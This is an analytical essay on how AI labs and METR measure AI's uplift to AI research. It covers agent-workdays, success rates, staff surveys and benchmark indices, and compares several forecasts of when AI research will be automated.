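The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

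METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", since a reader of the public report could reasonably have imagined 1.3. METR's uncertainty interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to establish whether the true figure is above or below 2.

The exact number matters because the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a twofold speedup. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra judges that it already has, based on the public version of METR's assessment, which she didn't work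 on.

METR's 1.9 can't be applied directly to this test, because the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate, while METR compares it with the rate over a particular 19-month period. In the invented example, the index rose by an average of 8 points a year. If it had risen at 9.5 points a year for a sustained part of that period, the recent 15.2 points would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest rate. The company and its critics could therefore accept the same data and still disagree about the threshold.

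### Asking Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 drew on a different kind of evidence, a staff survey. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing, and coarse answer options, and pointed to its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Sample size matters even when the answers are unanimous. Suppose 20 randomly chosen researchers all say that a model couldn't do a colleague's job. That result is compatible with up to 14% of the whole staff thinking that it could, and those people may be the ones who use the model most skilfully. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer seldom changes a conclusion, but it matters more in a small sample.

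METR objected more broadly that the report focused on whether AI could fully automate research, and so left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before then. METR's own assessment in November supports this objection. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this view largely on other evidence, including its own evaluations.

METR recommended more respondents, different framing and finer answer options for future surveys. A survey could also ask the same people the same questions every few months. If people consistently overestimate their uplift by half, the trend in their answers will still be right. The rise from about 4 to about 12 is less informative because the later figure comes from informal reports, not from the same questions put to a comparable group.

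### Three agent-workdays for every human one

OpenAI publishes more about inputs and activity than Anthropic does. OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, presented the figure as agents doing three days' work for every day's work researchers do.

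But running time doesn't measure what agents accomplish. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful adds as much to the total as one that fixes a serious bug in the same time, and four agents trying the same task count four times. An hour of successful agent work can also be worth several human hours, since agents are usually faster than people when they succeed. The ratio shows that use is growing quickly, but it doesn't measure uplift.

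Spending has the same limitation. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In its November report, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The company's own cost is probably lower than the list price, and researchers who don't pay for the agents themselves may use them for work that isn't worth the expense. Spending can also rise when people give the same tasks to a more expensive model.

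The number of experiments per active experimenter, a measure of activity, reached its highest level in August since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But August was an unusual month. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have critical cyberattack capabilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra models fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, and the total hardly changed.

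A count of experiments can't show a shift of this kind. If a researcher runs ten experiments on an older model instead of the ten planned for the newest one, the count doesn't change, but the laboratory may learn less about the model it most wants to improve. Between July 20 and August 6, more than half of the computing power for Astra experiments went to runs that mostly tested new safety and security measures. Those runs may have been very valuable, but they weren't meant to make the models more capable.

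### From 23% to 46%

Success rates come closer to measuring results. OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

Success without help is a stricter measure than success overall. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which agents succeeded earlier in the year involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeed on 60% of such tasks but need help with half of those successes, their unaided rate is 30%. Someone who compared a success rate that includes interventions with a later one that excludes them could conclude that agents had become worse.

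The bigger problem is that researchers change which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, the average success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task. Such a shift is plausible, since monitoring was among the categories of agent work that grew notably at OpenAI between January and August.

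Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI says its researchers have been delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this effect, because three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

OpenAI could distinguish the effect of better agents from the effect of different tasks by calculating what October's success rate would have been with March's mix of tasks. Better still, it could save a sample of tasks from March and give them to the newest agents.

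The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents succeed on 46% of the tasks with a clear outcome, which make up 60% of all tasks. If they succeed on 30% of the others, their overall rate is about 40%. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, so its mistakes add uncertainty.

| Figure | Kind | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Input | Whether the agents accomplished anything |
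| OpenAI: $2,400 of AI a day for the median researcher | Input | What the researcher gained from it |
| Anthropic: eight times as much code per engineer | Activity | How much the extra code is worth |
| OpenAI: record number of experiments per experimenter | Activity | What the experiments were for, and the growth in computing power |
| OpenAI: interventions in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Activity | How long each intervention took |
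| OpenAI: 46% unaided success | Output of single tasks | Changes in the tasks, and the cost of failures |
| Anthropic: staff reports of a 4-fold or 12-fold gain | Estimate of people's output | Errors in their own judgment |
| Anthropic: index growing 1.9 times as fast | Output of the laboratory | Work that is hard to check |

A drop in support questions, one of OpenAI's less prominent measures, may be better evidence of uplift than its larger numbers. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. Experts are therefore probably interrupted less. To estimate uplift from this, OpenAI would have to find out how long the questions used to take to answer and what the experts now do with that time.

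### Public contests and discoveries

Outsiders can check some kinds of research output. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Each new record is an algorithmic improvement with a precise size, a date and a description. In April 2026, one of METR's *Notes* classified the contributions of people and agents to the contest, to learn what such public contests reveal about the acceleration of AI research.

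Counting contributions alone has the same problem as counting code. Suppose people set eight records in half a year, each cutting the training time by 3%, while agents set twelve, each cutting it by 0.5%. Agents set 60% of the records but account for only about 20% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale. That 20% may still overstate their effect, because people might have found the same improvements without them a few weeks later.

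The contest has a fixed goal, an automatic check and a small model, so it favors agents and leaves out much of what a laboratory does. METR judged that Mythos 5.2 was much better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, relying mainly on a version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. A model can be very good at this kind of optimization and still be unlikely to automate a laboratory's research. The records also get harder to beat as contestants use up the obvious ideas. If AI doubles the contestants' effort while ideas become twice as hard to find, new records will appear at the old rate and AI will seem to have had no effect.

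In a METR note of August 2026, Cunningham and Rush use public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have sped up discovery. These records don't depend on a company's benchmarks or willingness to publish, and they cover the work of many people outside the AI laboratories.

Records of discoveries are hard to interpret. The number of security flaws found in a year depends on both how many people look for them and how productive each search is. A list of solved mathematical problems may give a minor puzzle the same weight as a famous conjecture. In algorithms, one large improvement can be worth more than a hundred small ones. Discoveries also take time to become public, so a series that ends in August 2026 mostly reflects what people could do with earlier models.

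A field's total growth rate can rise even when the growth rate of each of its parts does not. In Todd's example, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic came to make up more of it.

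In a simplified version, one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The same can happen to a count of discoveries if a fast-growing field makes up more and more of the total.

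### Why activity rises faster than results

Anthropic's gains are smaller on measures closer to the final result. Its engineers merge eight times as much code, its research staff reported getting four times as much done, and its models improve about twice as fast. OpenAI likewise expects its overall pace of progress to increase less than its measures of agent use, code and experiments.

Part of the reason is that the laboratory needs more than the activity that AI makes easier. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

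Researchers also tend to try their best ideas first. Suppose a team's ten most promising experiments each have a 20% chance of success, the next ten 10%, and the ten after that 5%. Tripling the number of experiments from 10 to 30 raises the expected successes from 2 to 3.5. A commenter on Kwa's note described something similar in product development, where people could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

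When work takes less effort, people also do more of it for each result. A researcher whose agent can repeat an experiment in an afternoon may run it five times instead of once. The extra runs might save her from building on a false result, but the five runs still produce only one finding.

Finally, results come later than the work behind them. A training method that researchers test in June may not appear in a finished model until the autumn, so October's benchmark scores partly reflect months when agents were weaker and people used them less. If this delay explains much of the gap, scores should rise even faster over the next few months, even if activity stops growing. If they don't, scarce computing power or weaker ideas are more likely explanations.

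## Forecasting when AI research will be automated

When a laboratory will automate its research depends on how fast its models improve and how far they still have to go. The simplest forecasts count how many times the time horizon still has to double and multiply that number by the months each doubling takes. More elaborate forecasts also include how much AI helps with research along the way.

### Choosing a milestone

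Forecasters use "automating AI research" for events that could be years apart. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines two of its milestones by what a company would give up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an Automated Coder exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher similarly. A company that has one would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, a third milestone, beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

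A company could pass the first two milestones and still employ many people, because both definitions compare AI alone with people alone, and people may still add something to what AI can do.

The group's dates also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a long pause would delay the milestones without proving the forecasts wrong.

### From a 40-hour horizon to a date

Suppose the milestone is an agent that completes half of the research tasks that would take one person a year, or about 2,000 hours. The forecast is then:

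months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon × discount ÷ current horizon)

The discount is the factor by which horizons are shorter on messy work than on test tasks.

A current horizon of 40 hours fits METR's latest results. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and nine months of growth at Kinniment and colleagues' 3.6-month doubling time would bring that to 68 hours. If we first lower the February figure by the 25 to 40% that METR's Alexander Barry attributed to errors in human times, the result is 41 to 51 hours.

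Going from 40 hours to 2,000 is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. That takes about 20 months at the recent rate, or about 40 months if horizons double every seven months, the average since 2019 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A tenfold discount for messy work adds 3.3 doublings. The dates in the table count from December 2026.

| Discount for messy work | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
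|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months (August 2028) | 40 months (spring 2030) |
| Tenfold | 32 months (August 2029) | 63 months (early 2032) |

The right discount is disputed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts it at 2 or 3 for randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, which adds four to six months at the faster rate. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41, which are for 80% success, would add about a year and a half. Both calculations assume that the ratio stays constant. If horizons on messy work are growing more slowly, the forecaster should also use the longer doubling time for that work.

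Requiring 80% success on year-long tasks, rather than 50%, adds another eight months to the forecast at the faster rate, because an agent's 80% horizon has been about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

Finally, the recent doubling time may already reflect some help from AI. Suppose agents have helped to shorten it to 3.6 months. A forecaster who then halves it because METR found that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast would count the same help twice. The forecaster should shorten the doubling time only to account for further acceleration.

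### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from a central estimate of 45 months, based on a doubling time of five months and a tenfold discount. The ranges are illustrative judgments.

| Input | Value for an earlier date | Value for a later date | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current horizon | 80 hours | 20 hours | 40 to 50 |
| Discount | 2 | 50 | 33 to 56 |
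| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 7 months | 32 to 63 |
| Required horizon | 200 hours | 20,000 hours | 28 to 61 |

If the current horizon, the discount or the required horizon is off by a factor of 2, the date moves by one doubling time, while the same error in the doubling time doubles or halves the wait. The required horizon matters as much as the doubling time here only because it could easily be wrong by a factor of 10.

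To get a probability for each date, a forecaster can draw all four inputs at random many times and calculate the result each time. Suppose each input has an 80% chance of falling within its range, errors are independent, and the inputs follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast is then 44 months away, in August 2030, with a 10% chance of the milestone coming before October 2028 and a 10% chance of it coming after early 2033. The required horizon accounts for about 40% of the variance, the doubling time for a third, the discount for a fifth and the current horizon for 4%.

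Better measurements of today's models would therefore narrow the forecast only a little. Even the 2.3-fold error in horizons that ErnestScribbler considered would shift it by only about four months at the faster rate. The forecast depends much more on whether the trend continues, and it may not, because the uneven steps in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found could recur on longer tasks.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes the fast recent growth partly to companies scaling up reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing power. They can't do this for long, which is a reason to expect growth to slow. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, the undiscounted forecast rises from 20 months to 28.

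### Whether a year's work needs a year-long horizon

The required horizon is so uncertain partly because long projects consist of shorter ones. In a March 2026 post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that longer tasks are easier to divide. A team can split a month-long project into parts and work on them in parallel, but several people can't share the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on everything before it. She thinks very few tasks inherently take a year, though a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture may be one.

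If this is entirely true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. An 80-hour horizon at 50% success is one doubling away, or less than four months. If "consistently" means 80% of the time, the 50% horizon would have to reach about 400 hours, which would take a year.

Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into short tasks will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. Research is probably harder to divide than software, since the result of one experiment often determines what the next should be.

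One of her colleagues at METR suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need. If that is the better measure, the horizon in one person's hours could soon grow much faster. A team might need only twice as long for a project with ten times as much work, so an agent whose horizon doubled in team time would appear to have a tenfold longer horizon in one person's hours.

### *AI 2027* and the shape of the curve

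*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast based on time horizons. Its milestone was a superhuman coder, which is somewhat stronger than an Automated Coder. The model behind the scenario gave a date of December 2028, while Eli Lifland's median was 2030. The scenario is set earlier because the group considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, although their medians were later. In the scenario, fully automated coding speeds up research so much that AI reaches superintelligence within the year.

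In the scenario, horizons also grow faster than exponentially. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9 doublings to our discounted milestone take 22 months, compared with 32 if every doubling takes 3.6 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time than the one before, they take 49 months.

The main objection to such a curve is that its shape determines the result. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, so even a milestone that requires a million-hour horizon is less than three years away. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa finds that one parameter for this shape in the group's later model could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

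Cotra's argument about dividing work is one reply, since it gives a reason for horizons to start growing faster at about their current length, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much faster. Lifland and colleagues accept that people disagree strongly about the curve, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They have since looked for other ways to measure how far AI is from that point.

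### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, has 33 parameters. It tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute produces better AI systems, which automate more coding. That speeds up research, which improves the algorithms and so raises effective compute again. After the Automated Coder milestone, better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, speeds up research further.

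At first, the time horizon required for an Automated Coder determined the estimate of how much effective compute it would need. Changing this requirement can move the forecast date considerably. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that alone brings the date forward by almost six months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

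In August, Lifland and colleagues began to put the most weight on coding uplift instead. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because a factor of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

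The result depends on how much AI already helps. If coding uplift in August was 1.3 rather than 2, the same calculation gives early 2029. If it was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, it gives autumn 2027.

Self-reports are also the main evidence for the doubling time. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the latest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

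One objection is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues reply that this would not change the trend unless the bias had grown, but that is true only for some kinds of bias. If everyone overstated uplift by a factor of 1.5, as developers in METR's first trial did, the true figures would be 0.83 and 2.67. Uplift minus 1 would then have started below zero, so it would have no doubling time.

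The three forecasters used the same model in August, but their final judgments about the Automated Coder differed widely.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### The November revision

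Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicted the model. From METR's estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

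They reached the new date by several routes:

- Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste, without any further acceleration, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives July or December 2027.
- Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
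- Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on data from one company. The last method could also overestimate the speed of future progress. It simulates the future thousands of times with random parameters and keeps the few simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November. If the model leaves out the real cause of that acceleration, the simulations it keeps are those whose parameters happen to produce the same acceleration for other reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted dates moved later.

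### Objections to a date in 2027

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's recent progress may owe as much to computing power for experiments as to AI labor. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more experiment compute when they become more productive. By Greenblatt's rule, doubling experiment compute relative to trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The labor uplift needed to explain a 1.9-fold speedup in progress then falls from 4.7 to 2.7.

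Tadepalli also finds the reported uplifts implausible. The 12-fold figure from Anthropic comes from informal polls in which staff answered with emoji. If working seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people, even a 7-fold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

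That comparison probably understates the uplift, because the researchers compared the latest models with an older one rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made them 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 2, still far below 7.

Supporters of an early date reply that METR saw internal data and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. They also reply that even if extra computing power explains more of it, Anthropic's models are still improving faster. The first of the five methods relies only on that pace continuing, whatever caused it. This second reply is weaker if the company can't keep increasing its computing power for experiments so quickly.

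Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. AI labor has roughly doubled the pace of progress without computing power becoming a bottleneck, which is evidence against the strictest views of that constraint, but the bottleneck could still appear later. Davidson is less confident of explosive acceleration than the AI Futures Project is, but he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without it.

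In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa built a simpler model in February 2026 to check whether the AI Futures Model's conclusions depended on its complexity. His milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research tasks, and he doesn't use time horizons. Two equations describe the model:

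S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is human labor, C is computing power and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks. α and ζ determine how much labor and computing power contribute, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and v describes how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

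Uplift enters the model through the term L / (1 − f), as in Amdahl's law. Automating half of the tasks doubles the labor on each remaining task, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, automating half of the tasks speeds up software progress by only 15%, and automating 99% makes it 2.5 times as fast.

A rough calculation gives a date close to the model's. Kwa assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. At the midpoints of his ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. Computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, the increase would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full simulation allows for slower growth in computing power, ideas getting harder to find, and help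 from AI, and gives a median in 2032.

The date depends mostly on β and v. The rough calculation gives the end of 2028 if v is at the fast end of its range and mid-2034 if it is at the slow end. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down.

The inputs are mostly educated guesses, and Kwa can't test the model on the past because AI automated very little research before 2025. In response, he says he deliberately made several conservative assumptions: horizons don't grow faster than exponentially, AI never automates quite everything, and more work on one task can't make up for less on another. His assumption that enough labor can always make up for scarce computing power favors an earlier date, but he argues that this matters little because the ratio between the two changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

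METR's November assessment suggests that the model is too slow in at least one respect. With α at 0.2, even a fourfold uplift would make software progress only 1.3 times as fast, well below the 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress that METR's figures imply. If METR's estimate holds up, the model's forecast of 2032 is probably too late.

### How past forecasts have fared

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway to her median. Of the 19 software tasks in the suite that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

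By March Cotra considered her forecast much too low, and guessed that agents would be able to do tasks of over 100 hours by the end of the year. In November METR's figure was about a working week. Her January median was too low by less than one doubling, and her revised guess looks too high by one or slightly more. Both errors amount to only a few months of progress. She also gave a 10% chance to the full automation of AI research during 2026. It hasn't happened, but a single outcome is almost no evidence about whether 10% was reasonable.

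In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by that August, but GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. He estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, and concluded that progress had sped up, but not by much.

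The slowdown in growth that *METR Time Horizons* expected to start in 2026 hasn't appeared so far either. METR still found a doubling time of 3.6 months in November. The same analysis guessed that AI companies would need agents with six-month horizons to double the pace of their research. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace with agents whose horizons are probably much shorter. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how useful imperfect agents would be.

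Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

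The results for individual measures vary much more. In August, uplift lagged far behind the other measures. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the horizons in *AI 2027* are over 100 times longer than those OpenAI and Google report for their own work at 80% success. His comparison includes hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

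Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress, and they have revised their dates by a year or more within months. Those who give a median of 2027 or 2032 will probably give a different date next year.

### Skeptics, panels and company targets

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. In their view, even after a model does well on tests, people still have to make it reliable and reorganize their work around it. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks in METR's November update and was not surprised that models do poorly on them.

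This argument applies more strongly to the wider economy than to AI research, because AI companies build the tools, adopt them immediately and can accept many failures. But choosing a research direction is the kind of open-ended work that the models still don't do well enough.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The panel answered before METR's assessment. Its milestone also covers law, medicine and other professions besides AI research, so a company could automate its research decades earlier without contradicting the panel.

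The panel does disagree with the AI Futures Project, which thinks top-expert-dominating AI, a harder milestone than the panel's, could well arrive before 2028. The dispute is mainly about what happens after AI research is automated. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to extend AI to other fields quickly. Tadepalli points out that people who forecast later dates often expect a delay at this step, for instance because data from other fields is slow to collect, and that METR's report contains no evidence on this.

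OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target rather than a forecast, and a company has reasons to choose an ambitious target. In the horizon calculation, March 2028 is 15 months away, and horizons would by then reach about 720 hours at the faster rate and 180 at the slower one. With a tenfold discount, they would reach 72 and 18 hours. The target is therefore plausible if an automated researcher needs to handle only a few weeks of work at a time, but unlikely if it needs to handle a year.

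Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true and should have been more precise, with intermediate steps. With only months left, the prediction still looks unlikely to come true, since METR doubts that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

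| Forecast or target | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 to January 2030 (medians) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Horizon calculation | Half of year-long research tasks, with a tenfold discount | August 2030 (median) |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% of AI research tasks automated | 2032 (median) |
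| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 to 2050 (medians) |

Averaging these dates would make no sense, because each row describes a different event.

### What should move a forecast

New horizon measurements will help show which growth rate is right, but it will take time. A 40-hour horizon would grow to about 400 hours by December 2027 if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and to about 130 hours if it doubles every seven months. After only six months, the horizons would be 127 and 72 hours, a difference that could fall within METR's usual margin of error.

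Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index is a quicker test of the November forecasts. If it speeds up again during the first half of 2027, the AI Futures Project's dates become more credible. If it slows towards its old rate, a one-off jump probably explains much of the recent acceleration. Tadepalli's main objection would be much weaker if Anthropic published data showing that growth in its computing power for experiments had stayed on trend.

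The most informative evidence about how much delay forecasters should allow for messy work would come from work that no program can check. They should shorten the delay if METR's staff start to run AI-designed evaluations because they want the results, and lengthen it if several more generations of models fail to design such evaluations while their time horizons keep doubling.

If a team of agents finished a research project of several months with no existing solution to copy, that would suggest the required horizon is nearer 200 hours than 2,000. That alone would make the faster forecast a year earlier.

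OpenAI's question about headcount comes close to measuring the AI Futures Project's milestones directly. The median researcher would now give up 40% of their colleagues rather than go back to GPT-5.2. If companies asked every few months what share of colleagues people would give up rather than work without any AI, software engineers' answer would have to approach 100% before an Automated Coder arrived. If their answer stayed near 40% through 2027, that would be strong evidence for a later date.
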